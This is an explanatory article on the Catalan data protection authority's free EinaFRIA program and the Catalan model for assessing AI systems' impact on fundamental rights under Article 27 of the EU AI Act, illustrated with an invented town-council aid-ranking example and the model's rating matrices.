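# The Catalan data protection authority's free tool for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights

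## What was released, and who has to assess AI systems

An organisation makes a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before it uses an AI system, to work out how the system could harm people's fundamental rights and what the organisation will do about it. The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies and some private companies to make one. On 7 October 2026 the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) published a free desktop program that guides organisations through the assessment. The program follows the Catalan model, an assessment method that APDCAT issued as a document in January 2025.

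The program's files are named EinaFRIA (*eina* is Catalan for "tool") and carry the version number 1.0.0. Rijo (2026) described the release in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, written for the trade news site PPC Land. The download page offers one build each for Windows, macOS and Linux, a 12-page manual, and an example assessment in the program's own file format. The interface is available in Catalan, Spanish and English, and users can switch languages at any point without losing their work. An assessment takes six steps. For each right that the AI system may affect, the user rates four indicators on a four-level scale, then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates the risk that remains. The user can export the finished assessment as a PDF or Word file.

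For each build, APDCAT lists a SHA-256 checksum, a 64-character string computed from the file's contents. If a user computes the checksum of the downloaded copy and gets the same string, the copy matches the file APDCAT described. This check detects a damaged or swapped download, but it doesn't test whether the program works well.

APDCAT calls the example assessment illustrative and tells users to adapt it to their own system and context. Changing only the names would produce a report that looks complete but describes a different system. The manual recommends keeping the Catalan model, a PDF, at hand while using the program.

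APDCAT says the application runs on the user's own device and "does not establish remote connections". This matters because an honest assessment of, for example, a system that screens benefit claims would record which groups it might treat unfairly and which safeguards are missing, and few organisations would want that on someone else's server. Users who don't want to rely on APDCAT's assurance can run the program on a computer with no network connection. APDCAT also says that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization", and that the organisation remains responsible for analysing them in the context of the specific system. The program combines the user's ratings but cannot check whether they are right.

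### What authority the program has

APDCAT supervises the protection of personal data in Catalonia's public sector, including town councils, public hospitals and the departments of the Catalan government, and in private bodies that carry out public functions. Spain's national data protection agency oversees data protection at commercial banks, even those with head offices in Barcelona, but these banks can still download and use APDCAT's program.

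Use of the program is voluntary. Article 27 of the AI Act creates the duty to assess but does not specify any software or method. It requires the AI Office, the European Commission unit that helps carry out the Act, to write an official questionnaire. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, the Commission invited comments on a draft of that questionnaire until 15 January 2027 and said that organisations under the duty will need to use the final version. It also plans to offer the questionnaire as an automated tool on its AI Act website.

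The draft appeared less than six weeks after APDCAT's release, and it limits what the program can do for anyone legally required to do an assessment. An exported report can contain the analysis behind the official form, but it cannot replace the form. Once the Commission's automated version is running, it will also be a free alternative with a legal standing that APDCAT cannot give its own program.

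The results are also not binding. A low rating does not authorise an organisation to use a system, and APDCAT does not approve the report. The program sends nothing out, so APDCAT sees an assessment only if the organisation hands it over. APDCAT also has an earlier, separate desktop program for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires before high-risk processing of personal data. That program's leaflet, *Data Protection Impact Assessment tool*, describes its reports as non-binding too.

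In the Croatian edition of the Catalan model, on which the new program is based, APDCAT (2025) attributes the opinions to the authors and adds that they do not necessarily reflect its official position. On that wording, an organisation that followed the method exactly could not cite it as the regulator's reading of the law.

### The legal terms

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, though its parts take effect on different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

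The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An organisation's duties depend mostly on the system's purpose. The Spanish government's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a handbook for public administrations, divides systems into those with prohibited uses, high-risk systems, systems subject to transparency rules, and all others.

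A high-risk system is one in a category for which the Act sets its strictest duties short of a ban. A system can enter that class by two routes. Under Article 6(1) it is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety check under EU law. Under Article 6(2) it is high-risk because its purpose appears in a list, Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

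- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only systems on the Annex III list can trigger the duty in Article 27. Some systems within the eight areas are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance when they only perform a narrow procedural task like sorting incoming documents by type. The provider has to document its judgement that a system is not high-risk before the system goes on the market, and the authorities can ask to see this documentation. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

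The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a city council that ranks applicants with it is a deployer. A council that commissions a system from a contractor and puts it into service under the council's name is both provider and deployer. The Spanish handbook has a separate chapter on the roles a public administration can hold, with examples, and lists distributor as another possible role.

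The distinction between providers and deployers determines who must do which assessment. Article 27 applies to deployers, because a system's effect on people's rights depends heavily on where and on whom an organisation uses it. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks to fundamental rights, but under other articles and as part of showing that the product conforms to the Act. DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a page from the university of the Catalan model's lead author, presents impact on fundamental rights as a key component of both assessments. A provider can therefore use the Catalan model at the design stage, although Article 27 does not require it to.

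The rights come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which the EU institutions proclaimed in 2000 and which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since December 2009. The Charter groups rights under dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. Besides privacy and data protection, it covers non-discrimination, the rights of the child, access to social security and the right to a fair trial, among others. A FRIA therefore has a wider scope than a DPIA. For example, an AI system can keep all personal data secure and still reject benefit claims from one neighbourhood more often than from another.

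DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* points out that some organisations have to carry out both assessments for the same system. DPD en xarxa is a Catalan network of data protection officers. The GDPR requires public bodies and some other organisations to appoint these officers to advise on compliance and monitor it.

### Who must assess under Article 27

The duty did not appear in the Commission's original proposal for the Act in 2021. Simón Castellano (2025), in *L'avaluació d'impacte en els drets fonamentals de l'ús d'intel·ligència artificial*, calls that an initial oversight by the European legislator. The European Parliament then proposed an assessment by nearly every deployer of an Annex III system. The version that became law is narrower and applies to three groups:

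- public bodies that deploy an Annex III system
- private organisations that provide public services and deploy an Annex III system in doing so
- any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to assess the creditworthiness of individuals or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance

The Act's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may be providing public services. The Act has no complete list, and it will be hard to tell whether some contractors and charities provide public services. The draft template comes with a draft notice explaining which deployers have to carry out an assessment, so some of this may become clearer when the Commission finalises the text.

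Whether a deployer of a high-risk system must carry out a FRIA depends partly on who the deployer is. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk whoever uses it, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. A city council must carry out a FRIA before using it to rank applicants for municipal jobs. A chain of clothing shops that ranks applicants with the same product does not have to, because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. The applicants it rejects may suffer the same harm. The chain still has the ordinary duties of a deployer of a high-risk system, such as human oversight, and it may well have to carry out a DPIA.

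Article 27 also exempts AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which means digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The cases below assume that the duty has taken effect and that the system counts as high-risk.

| Deployer and use | FRIA under Article 27? | Reason |
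|---|---|---|
| Town council deciding who qualifies for a social benefit | Yes | A public body, and a listed use |
| Private foundation running a publicly funded school, marking entrance exams | Yes | A private provider of a public service, and a listed use |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | Credit scoring of individuals counts whatever the deployer's legal form |
| Bank looking for fraudulent card payments | No | The credit category excludes fraud detection |
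| Insurer pricing car insurance | No | The insurance category covers only life and health |
| Municipal water company controlling the safety of the supply | No | Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure |

The obligation applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on its own earlier assessment or one made by the provider, but it must update the information when something material changes. For example, a hospital group that introduces the same triage system at a second site can reuse its first assessment if the two sites have similar patients and procedures.

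An organisation outside Article 27 can also use the program, since the method does not depend on the user having a legal duty. The clothing chain, for example, might want to know how its software treats older applicants before a rejected candidate raises the question in court.

### When the duty starts

Deployers originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Union's legislators explained in recital 40 that technical standards and guidance for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the old date would have unjustifiably raised the cost of compliance. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original compliance date.

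The recital postpones the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 27 is in Section 3. It also gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk systems that are products or parts of products, but that date does not affect the FRIA, which concerns only Annex III systems. The European Commission's November notice likewise gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which deployers must comply with Article 27.

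Material from before the change can mislead readers about when the assessment becomes mandatory and who must do it. APDCAT (2025), in a September 2025 announcement of its director's trip to Brussels, described the assessment as mandatory from August 2026 for all developers of high-risk AI projects. *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights* (2025), a report in the newspaper Ara that November, also gave August 2026 as the start date. That date was correct under the law at the time, but "all developers" was inaccurate even then because Article 27 applies to certain deployers.

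As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require anyone to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The GDPR's duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already applies, and a public body planning a high-risk system will often have to do one now. An organisation that completes a FRIA early can find out which facts it lacks while there is still time to demand them from a supplier in a contract, which is harder once the system is running. Some work will be repeated, because the answers will have to go into the Commission's template later.

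Article 111(2) of the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's definition of "operators" includes deployers. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption applies by type and model, so if a provider lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same unchanged design are also covered.

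A bank that starts using a credit-scoring product in 2028 might therefore argue that it does not have to do an assessment if the product was first sold in 2026. The recital is mainly about providers and placing products on the market, so it does not clearly settle whether a new deployer is exempt, and a bank would be unwise to rely on that argument. Public authorities have less room to argue this, because the Act as adopted in 2024 required providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even for old systems.

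### Where the Catalan model came from

The Catalan model was developed within DPD en xarxa. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the working group, which included public and private organisations. In its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), a submission for an international prize among privacy regulators, APDCAT says the network both developed and tested the model. The people who wrote it were thus close to those who would have to use it, since a data protection officer in a council or hospital is a likely person to be asked to assess a new AI system.

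APDCAT presented the result to the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025, International Data Protection Day. In its announcement, APDCAT called it the first methodology of its kind in Europe "applied to specific cases". That qualification is needed because other methods for assessing AI and fundamental rights already existed, including one the Dutch government published in 2021. APDCAT added four assessments of real systems, worked through with the organisations concerned. Rijo reports that, according to the Politecnico, these cases showed that the procedure could be simplified by doing without long checklists.

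In the 64-page combined template from DPD en xarxa, the data protection assessment takes up about forty pages, with separate parts on legal basis, individual rights and security controls. The FRIA takes up only the last five, which contain a planning questionnaire and a set of rating tables. A short form is easier to finish but leaves more to the judgement of whoever fills it in, and the same is true of the program.

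Other authorities soon took an interest in the model, though they have adopted it in different ways. Croatia's data protection authority hosts a translation on its website, which Croatian organisations can read and apply but are not obliged to. The document's licence permits copying with credit but forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions, so a body that wants to publish its own adaptation needs APDCAT's consent.

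The Basque Country went further, with a formal agreement between regulators. AVPD (2025), the Basque data protection authority, announced on 5 June 2025 that it and APDCAT would encourage the bodies they supervise to use the model as a reference method for identifying the risks of AI and choosing measures against them. This agreement does not make the model compulsory either.

The evidence for Brazil is thinner. At the CIDAI 2025 congress on artificial intelligence, APDCAT's data protection officer Joana Marí Cardona said that Brazil, Croatia and the Basque Country were already using the model as a reference. Rijo's account of the remark does not include the name of any Brazilian institution or the number of completed assessments. A translation, an agreement and a mention at a congress show that regulators find the model worth passing on, but they are weak evidence of how many organisations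 have used it or how well it worked.

Marí Cardona also told the congress that APDCAT was designing an application to automate the identification and mitigation of risks. The authority had done similar work before. According to APDCAT, its renewed DPIA program replaced a version from 2020. The software released in October 2026 fits Marí Cardona's description, although version 1.0.0 automates only part of the work. It supplies the sequence of forms and combines the ratings, but the organisation still has to work out what its system does and whom it could harm.

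## Describing the system and selecting the rights at stake

In the first two of the program's six steps, the user records what the AI system does and whom it affects. Users can move between steps without losing data, which helps if they notice a gap in the description while working on the ratings.

Step 1 has fields for the system's name, version and owner, the AI models inside it, and a short description. Rijo reports that the user can't save a project until it has a name. The version and the models matter more to the assessment, because a supplier can replace the language model inside a product without renaming the product, and the old ratings may then be wrong.

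Two other questions are worth settling first. In its combined template, DPD en xarxa has the organisation state at the outset whether the project involves an AI practice that the Act prohibits, and whether a less intrusive method, such as synthetic data, would give the same results. The project ends if the practice is prohibited, and a less intrusive method may remove some risks before anyone has to rate them.

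### The six questions of Section A

Step 2 is Section A, the first part of the planning questionnaire in the Catalan model. Its six questions cover the system's aims, its main features, the countries of use, the types of data, the people affected and the people responsible. DPD en xarxa requires detail "sufficient to assess the specific scenarios and risk indicators".

In this invented example, a Catalan town council receives 2,000 applications a year for emergency aid, such as help with overdue rent or an electricity bill. It buys a system that ranks the applications by urgency and uses the applicant's neighbourhood as an input. Caseworkers start at the top of the ranking, and in most years the fund runs out before December. Households with children follow a separate urgent procedure and never enter the ranking.

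| Question | The council's answer | What a vague answer would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | To rank applications so that caseworkers open the most urgent first. Caseworkers, not the system, grant or refuse aid. | From "modernise social services", nobody could tell what happens to a person whom the system ranks wrongly, or how serious that is. |
| Main features | A model trained on the council's decisions from 2019 to 2025 gives each application a score from 0 to 100. Caseworkers see the score and the rank. | "AI support for staff" leaves out the training data, the likeliest source of bias. |
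| Countries | Spain, in this municipality only. | "Europe" would suggest that the system suits towns with other populations and other aid rules. |
| Types of data | Income, rent arrears, employment, household size, neighbourhood, earlier applications, and health information if the applicant mentions an illness. | "Personal data" covers up both the neighbourhood and the health information, which the GDPR specially protects. |
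| People affected | Everyone in the applicant households, many of them in debt, elderly or newly arrived. Two neighbourhoods, where caseworkers used to refuse aid more often, send in 500 of the 2,000 applications. | With "residents", harm to 500 applicants would look negligible beside the population of the town. |
| People responsible | The supplier maintains the model, the head of social services decides how staff use the ranking, and the data protection officer coordinates the assessment. | With "the council", no named person has to get error rates from the supplier or carry out a measure. |

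The Catalan model, set out in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), measures exposure against the people potentially subject to the system, not the whole population. The answer in Section A about who is affected therefore sets the denominator for a later rating.

The published assessments show how easily a team can leave something out of the description. The one for ATENEA, a tablet voice assistant for people over 65 who live alone, lists age, telephone numbers and reminders among the types of data, but not voice recordings or voiceprints. The device listens continuously for its wake phrase, and users can choose to have it identify them by voice. The team dealt with both points later, in the risk analysis, so the omission did little damage. But if one department had written the description and another had done the ratings, the second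 might never have learned about the voiceprints.

Even a one-word answer to the question about countries can help reveal a risk. Another team assessed a system that predicts from medical images how cancer patients will respond to treatment. The team gave the area of use as worldwide, but the developers were training the system on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries. The team went on to analyse the risk that the predictions could be less accurate for patients from ethnic groups missing from the training data.

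### Sections B, C and D

The planning questionnaire has 20 questions in all, and 14 of them come after Section A.

In Section B, the organisation answers four questions about the legal context. It lists the rights the system may affect, the legal instruments that protect them, the most important courts or bodies, and the most relevant decisions and provisions. The last question is the hardest to answer well. The ATENEA team listed three rulings of Spain's Constitutional Court and three statutes, including the 2004 law on violence against women, without explaining how any of them relates to a voice assistant. The cancer team wrote "not applicable". Neither answer helps much later on, because Mantelero and colleagues want the gravity of a harm to be judged in light of case law. For the council, one court ruling on indirect discrimination in welfare would be more useful than a page of statutes.

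Section C has two questions about existing controls, one on the organisation's procedures for assessing effects on rights, including any participation by stakeholders, and one on earlier assessments, such as a DPIA. Controls that already work belong in the first round of ratings. If the council counts its staff training there and then enters it again later as a new measure, it will record an improvement that didn't happen.

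Section D, the longest, has eight questions on stakeholders and due diligence. The organisation identifies the main groups affected, other stakeholders who should be involved, and public authorities with a role. It also states whether business partners took part in the assessment, whether the provider checked its supply chain and promoted rights standards among its suppliers, whether anyone has told the public about possible effects, and whether managers and purchasing staff have been trained in fundamental rights.

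The program contains Section A and the first question of Section B. Rijo's outline of the six steps includes no separate stage for the rest of Section B or for Sections C and D, although those questions could appear as fields within another stage. If an organisation doesn't find these 13 questions on screen, it can take them from the model's PDF and file its answers with the exported report.

### Choosing rights from the Charter

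The Charter sets out rights in 50 articles, and the safest way to choose the relevant ones is to go through them all. A university team did this for a system that predicts which students will drop out. The team kept four rights and gave a reason for each. It also recorded that it had ruled out the right to education because the system did not limit access to education.

For each right, it helps to separate risks in the system from risks in its setting. As an example of a risk in the system, Mantelero and colleagues describe an AI system that assesses eligibility for social benefits and discriminates against groups under-represented in its training data. Their example of a risk in the setting is video surveillance. The same cameras and software may be proportionate in a high-crime area but unjustified elsewhere, where they still intrude on privacy and can discourage people from joining a protest.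 Equipment around the system can also cause harm, as when a cancer detection tool misses tumours because the scanner produces poor images.

The town council has risks of both kinds. Its system was trained on decisions in which caseworkers refused aid more often in two neighbourhoods, so it may rank people from those neighbourhoods too low. Better training data could reduce that risk, but the fund would still run out before the end of the year, so people ranked low could get no help. Caseworkers who trust the ranking may also never look closely at the applications near the bottom.

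Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds "such as" sex, race, ethnic or social origin, property, disability and age. The list does not include neighbourhood, but if most of the town's migrant families live in the same two neighbourhoods, a system that uses addresses can put them at a disadvantage even without data on where they come from. The council therefore keeps non-discrimination, along with two other rights.

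| Right | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | Keep | Neighbourhood can stand in for ethnic or social origin, and past refusals shaped the model |
| Social assistance (Article 34) | Keep | A household with too low a rank may get help late or find the fund empty |
| Protection of personal data (Article 8) | Keep | The system profiles every applicant from financial data and, in some cases, health information |
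| Rights of the child (Article 24) | Set aside | Households with children follow a separate procedure without the system |
| Effective remedy (Article 47) | Set aside | Every applicant gets a written decision and can appeal, and the score and rank are on file |
| Freedom of movement and residence (Article 45) | Set aside | The system uses addresses but does not restrict where people live |

The last three rows take a few minutes to write and are easy to skip. Without them, someone who reads the report two years later can't tell a right the council considered from one it forgot. The reasons also show when to reconsider a right the council set aside. If the council moves families with children into the ordinary ranking, its reason for setting aside Article 24 no longer holds.

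The ATENEA assessment has no such record. Its team named six rights in Section B but rated only five, leaving out access to services of general interest. The team may have merged this right with an overlapping one that it did rate, access to services of general economic interest, but readers can't be sure.

A right belongs on the list even when there is a strong public interest in limiting it. Mantelero and colleagues weigh competing rights against each other only after rating the impact on each one. If the council dropped data protection at this stage because emergency aid is important, it would be weighing the two before rating the impact on data protection.

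### When the assessment can stop

Mantelero and colleagues let an organisation stop at the planning phase, before the risk analysis, if the system clearly poses no risk to the people concerned. The organisation can reach this conclusion only when selecting the rights at stake. The rating scales start at "low" because they assume that no risk is ever zero, so any right that goes forward receives at least a low impact rating.

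"Clear" is a demanding standard, and even software that predicts which street lamps will fail may not meet it. If the software learns from residents' complaints, neighbourhoods that complain less could stay dark for longer. A council that expected to stop here would then have to consider whether it treats residents of different neighbourhoods equally.

Article 27 applies to organisations with a legal duty whatever the assessment finds. Even if they stop early, they will still have to fill in the official template and, according to the European Commission, notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A public body that finds no risk should therefore record how it reached that conclusion.

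### Why the questionnaire is short and the team mixed

Mantelero and colleagues argue that no questionnaire could cover everything, because the uses of AI, their settings and the people affected vary too much. They offer a list of general questions and expect each organisation to add its own. The town council, for example, would want to know how often applications from each neighbourhood succeeded before the system was introduced, and what happens to the applications still waiting when the fund is empty. Neither question is in the general list, and a much longer list might well have missed them. The university team also opposed checklists, because they are unsuited to examining the different aspects of a right in depth.

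The drawback is that "not applicable" is always an easy answer. The cancer team answered "no" or "not applicable" to nearly every question on due diligence. Mantelero and colleagues conclude from the published cases that the questionnaire guides organisations effectively and covers all the relevant areas. However, the people who tested it belonged to the working group behind the model and could discuss their drafts with a specialist in these assessments. An organisation that downloads the program has no such specialist, so the cases provide little evidence of how well the questionnaire works for a beginner.

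The form is short, so the model relies on the expertise of the people who complete it. Mantelero and colleagues describe the assessment as expert work that requires knowledge of fundamental rights, AI design and the social setting, and that a layperson can't carry out. In the town council, each specialist would notice problems that the others would miss. A lawyer would recognise that the use of neighbourhoods may amount to indirect discrimination. A data specialist could test whether equally urgent applications get lower scores in some districts. A social worker might know that people in one district apply late because the nearest office is an hour away by bus.

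In practice the work often starts with the data protection officer, who, as the cancer team noted, can be expected to know the law on data protection and privacy but not necessarily the law on other rights. The officer can consult a specialist on non-discrimination or health care once the affected rights are known, but identifying those rights already requires a good understanding of what each one protects. A small council without that knowledge could bring in an outside lawyer just to select the rights, since any right it overlooks at this stage never gets a rating.

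### Whether affected people should take part

In the Catalan model, affected people's participation is optional. Mantelero and colleagues write that it "may help" in judging likelihood and severity. In Section D, the organisation names the affected groups and the other stakeholders who should be involved, but it has to state whether they took part only if they are business partners, so it could answer every question without speaking to anyone affected.

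Involvement varies across the published cases. The ATENEA team involved older people in developing the assistant's functions from the start, and worked with family and professional carers on the design. A company that assessed a tool for filling internal vacancies informed workers' representatives, but named its own legal, data and security teams as the outside stakeholders who should be involved. The cancer team named patients' associations, which is a better answer but still only states who should be consulted.

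Campaigners in Spain want more than this. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, call for "active and impactful" participation in these assessments. CECU, a Spanish federation of consumers and users, coordinated and edited their report. The report is associated with IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations that defend human rights in digital technology. "Impactful" is the more demanding standard, and the council would not meet it by inviting applicants to a meeting after it had signed the contract and fixed the ratings.

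Russo Botero and Scott also call for transparency mechanisms, so that others can oversee the assessments and enforce the duty. Outsiders can't check whether participation changed anything if they never see the assessment. APDCAT's program doesn't send any data out, so outsiders can see the report only if the organisation chooses to share it.

One reason to ask for participation is that applicants may know things that the lawyer and the data specialist can't find in the town council's files. The files show that caseworkers refused many applications from the two neighbourhoods as "incomplete". Former applicants might explain that the form required a tenancy contract, and that many people there sublet a room without one. In that case, the system would have learned to treat a missing document as a sign of lower need. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, guidance from a European centre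 for non-profit law, includes consultation in every phase, partly to test assumptions of this kind. Consultation also brings in people who don't share the council's interest in finding that a system it has already paid for is safe.

There are reasons for the model not to make participation compulsory. Article 27 of the AI Act does not list consultation among the required contents of an assessment, and recital 96 says only that deployers "could" involve stakeholders where appropriate, so compulsory participation would go beyond the law. Organisations also have many systems to assess, and requiring a public meeting for each one would soon lead to meetings held only to have them on record. An early draft of the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI took a middle position by tying the amount of engagement to the level of risk. The adopted version, however, made stakeholder engagement a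 separate part of the process.

The model's defenders can also point out that participation is covered elsewhere in the same body of work. DPD en xarxa's combined template has a heading for the opinion of data subjects, though in the data protection part. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics note for EU-funded researchers, has a section on the role of participation.

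The argument from proportion is the best of these, and it justifies a lighter assessment for many systems. It doesn't justify one for the town council, because applicants may lose their home or their electricity if the ranking is wrong. Before rating anything, the council could interview former applicants from both neighbourhoods, talk to a local tenants' association, and note in the assessment which answers it changed as a result.

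## Rating probability, exposure, gravity and effort

Once an organisation has chosen the rights at stake, it rates four indicators for each right. Probability is how likely the harmful outcome is to occur. Exposure is how much of the population subject to the system it could affect. Gravity is how seriously it would harm people's exercise of the right, and effort is how hard it would be for those affected to overcome the harm and reverse its effects. The town council kept three rights, so it must make twelve ratings.

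The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Mantelero and colleagues divide each of these into two factors. Probability and exposure combine to give likelihood, while gravity and effort combine to give severity. In the model, "likelihood" means only this combined level, which the user never rates directly, although in everyday English the word means much the same as "probability". The Croatian edition uses *vjerojatnost* for both, so its readers have to tell them apart by their place in the table.

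### The four scales

Each indicator has four levels, which the model defines in words.

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The harm is unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of the identified people could be affected | Only minor harm to the exercise of rights | People can overcome the harm without trouble (time spent correcting information, annoyance) |
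| Medium | The harm may occur | Some of them could be affected | Significant harm | People can overcome it with some difficulty (extra costs, fear, stress, minor physical ailments) |
| High | There is a high probability that the harm will occur | Most of them could be affected | Serious harm | People can overcome it only with serious difficulty (economic loss, damage to property, worse health) |
| Very high | The harm is very likely to occur | Almost all of them could be affected | Serious or even irreversible harm | People cannot overcome it (long-term illness, death) |

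Some neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. A serious harm that people can reverse fits both "high" and "very high" gravity, because both definitions include the word "serious". Irreversible harm also raises the ratings for both gravity and effort, since nobody can overcome a harm that is irreversible. The two variables therefore overlap at the top of their scales, although Mantelero and colleagues describe a matrix as combining two independent variables.

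Only the effort scale comes with examples, and they suit an individual with a wrong entry in a file better than a group that a system has disadvantaged. A family that misses out on emergency aid may suffer both stress, an example of medium effort, and economic loss, an example of high effort. The council has to decide which level fits its case and write down why.

### Evidence for a rating

To estimate likelihood, Mantelero and colleagues point to earlier cases in comparable situations and to analysis and simulation of possible scenarios of use. The town council could do both before the system goes live. It could ask other towns that use the product how often caseworkers had to correct the ranking, and it could run last year's applications through the model again with only the addresses changed. If a family drops 300 places when its address is changed to one in either of the two neighbourhoods,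 the council has direct evidence that the address affects the ranking.

Assessors can use the same sources to rate severity, but here Mantelero and colleagues put more weight on legal analysis, so the case law listed in Section B becomes useful. The seriousness of a harm usually depends on how intense the interference is, what consequences it has, and how long it lasts. Intensity depends in turn on the importance of the legally protected interest. Assessors should also consider whether the people affected are vulnerable or depend on the organisation, as applicants for emergency aid do.

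Organisations are more likely to have useful records on effort than on the other indicators. The council knows how long its appeals take, how many succeed, and whether the fund still had money when they did. A formal right of appeal is little indication of the effort involved if the decision usually arrives in January.

The template has room for a reason beside each rating, and the quality of that reason matters more than the label. For example, the cancer team and the ATENEA team both supported their probability rating for data protection by noting that the project was subject to ethics and data protection assessments, but the cancer team chose low and the ATENEA team chose medium. ATENEA's constant listening may well justify the higher rating, but the existence of an assessment is weak evidence of how often a harm will occur, and its findings would be better evidence.

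### From four ratings to one result

The calculation has three steps, and the organisation repeats them for every right:

1. Combine probability and exposure to get likelihood.
2. Combine gravity and effort to get severity.
3. Combine likelihood and severity to get the overall impact on that right.

Each step uses a matrix, a grid with one input along the top and the other down the side. The user finds the cell where the two levels meet, and its colour shows the result. The cells in the likelihood and severity matrices also contain letters, such as "M/H" for medium and high, but these only repeat the inputs. The cells of the final matrix contain no text.

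The four published cases list both the inputs and the results, so most of the two matrices can be written out in words. Together, the cases cover 8 of the 16 cells for likelihood and 10 of the 16 for severity. With one exception, a given pair of levels produces the same result in both matrices, whichever input is higher. The table below therefore assumes that the matrices are identical and that the order of the inputs does not matter.

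| Likelihood or severity | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **High** | Medium | Medium | High (no example) | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high (no example) |

No example shows the result for high with high or very high with very high, but both can be inferred fairly safely. Low with low gives low and medium with medium gives medium, so high with high should give high. Very high with very high cannot give a lower result than high with very high. The result for low probability with very high exposure is less certain because the examples disagree. The cancer team and the company with the tool for internal vacancies both got medium, but the ATENEA team got low twice.

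The final matrix is harder to recover because the university and the company used one set of results, while the cancer and ATENEA teams used another with some higher values. The table includes the ratings the teams redid after choosing measures.

| Likelihood and severity, in either order | University and company | Cancer and ATENEA |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | Low | Medium |
| Low and high | Medium | No example |
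| Low and very high | Medium | No example |
| Medium and medium | Medium | Medium |
| Medium and high | Medium | High |
| Medium and very high | No example | High |
| High and high | No example | High |
| High and very high | No example | Very high |
| Very high and very high | No example | Very high |

None of the cases combines low with low, which would almost certainly give low. The results differ for two pairs, low with medium and medium with high, and the cases don't show which result is intended. Teams in the same working group, using the same template, got different results from the same inputs. A program that looks up the result prevents this kind of error.

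Users can find out which version the program applies by entering a right as a test, with medium probability, very high exposure, medium gravity and medium effort. In all the cases, this combination gives high likelihood and medium severity. If the program then shows a medium overall impact, it applies the same version as the university and the company. If it shows a high impact, it applies the version used by the other two teams. Users can also compare the result with the coloured matrix in the model's PDF.

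### Four levels and an ordered label

Mantelero and colleagues chose matrices because they are relatively easy to use and explain. Matrices have no standard size, and practitioners use 3×3, 4×4, 5×5, 5×4 and 6×4 grids. The group chose 4×4 for three reasons. An even number of levels has no middle one, so assessors are less likely to settle on the average. Two of the four levels are "high" and "very high", which matches the AI Act's focus on high risk. The scale also avoids unnecessary divisions at the lower end, which matters less under that approach.

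The result is an ordered label. "High" is worse than "medium", but the method doesn't define by how much, and the step from low to medium may differ from the step from high to very high. Averaging or subtracting labels is therefore meaningless. Some of the terms used to describe the model can suggest otherwise. APDCAT writes that the model translates abstract principles "into variables and indices", and Rijo describes the program's output as a "four-level risk score". Mantelero's group more carefully calls the variables ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no unit, and puts the word "measuring" in quotation marks.

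An ordered label can still be useful. According to Mantelero and colleagues, an organisation must rate an impact before it can choose measures in proportion to it. It also needs ratings from before and after the measures to show that they reduced the risk.

### No overall score for the system

The impact is calculated separately for each right, with no overall score. An organisation can report that a system has a medium impact on non-discrimination and a low one on data protection, but not that its impact on fundamental rights is "low to medium". Mantelero and colleagues contrast this with cybersecurity, where a single overall level is common. In their example, a system's low impact on data protection and high impact on freedom of expression can't be combined into a medium impact.

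Their reason is that the law requires an organisation to assess the possible harm to each right independently, so a small effect on one right can't compensate for a large effect on another. For example, storing a person's data securely doesn't make up for silencing them. Averaging would also let organisations lower their score by listing rights that their system barely affects.

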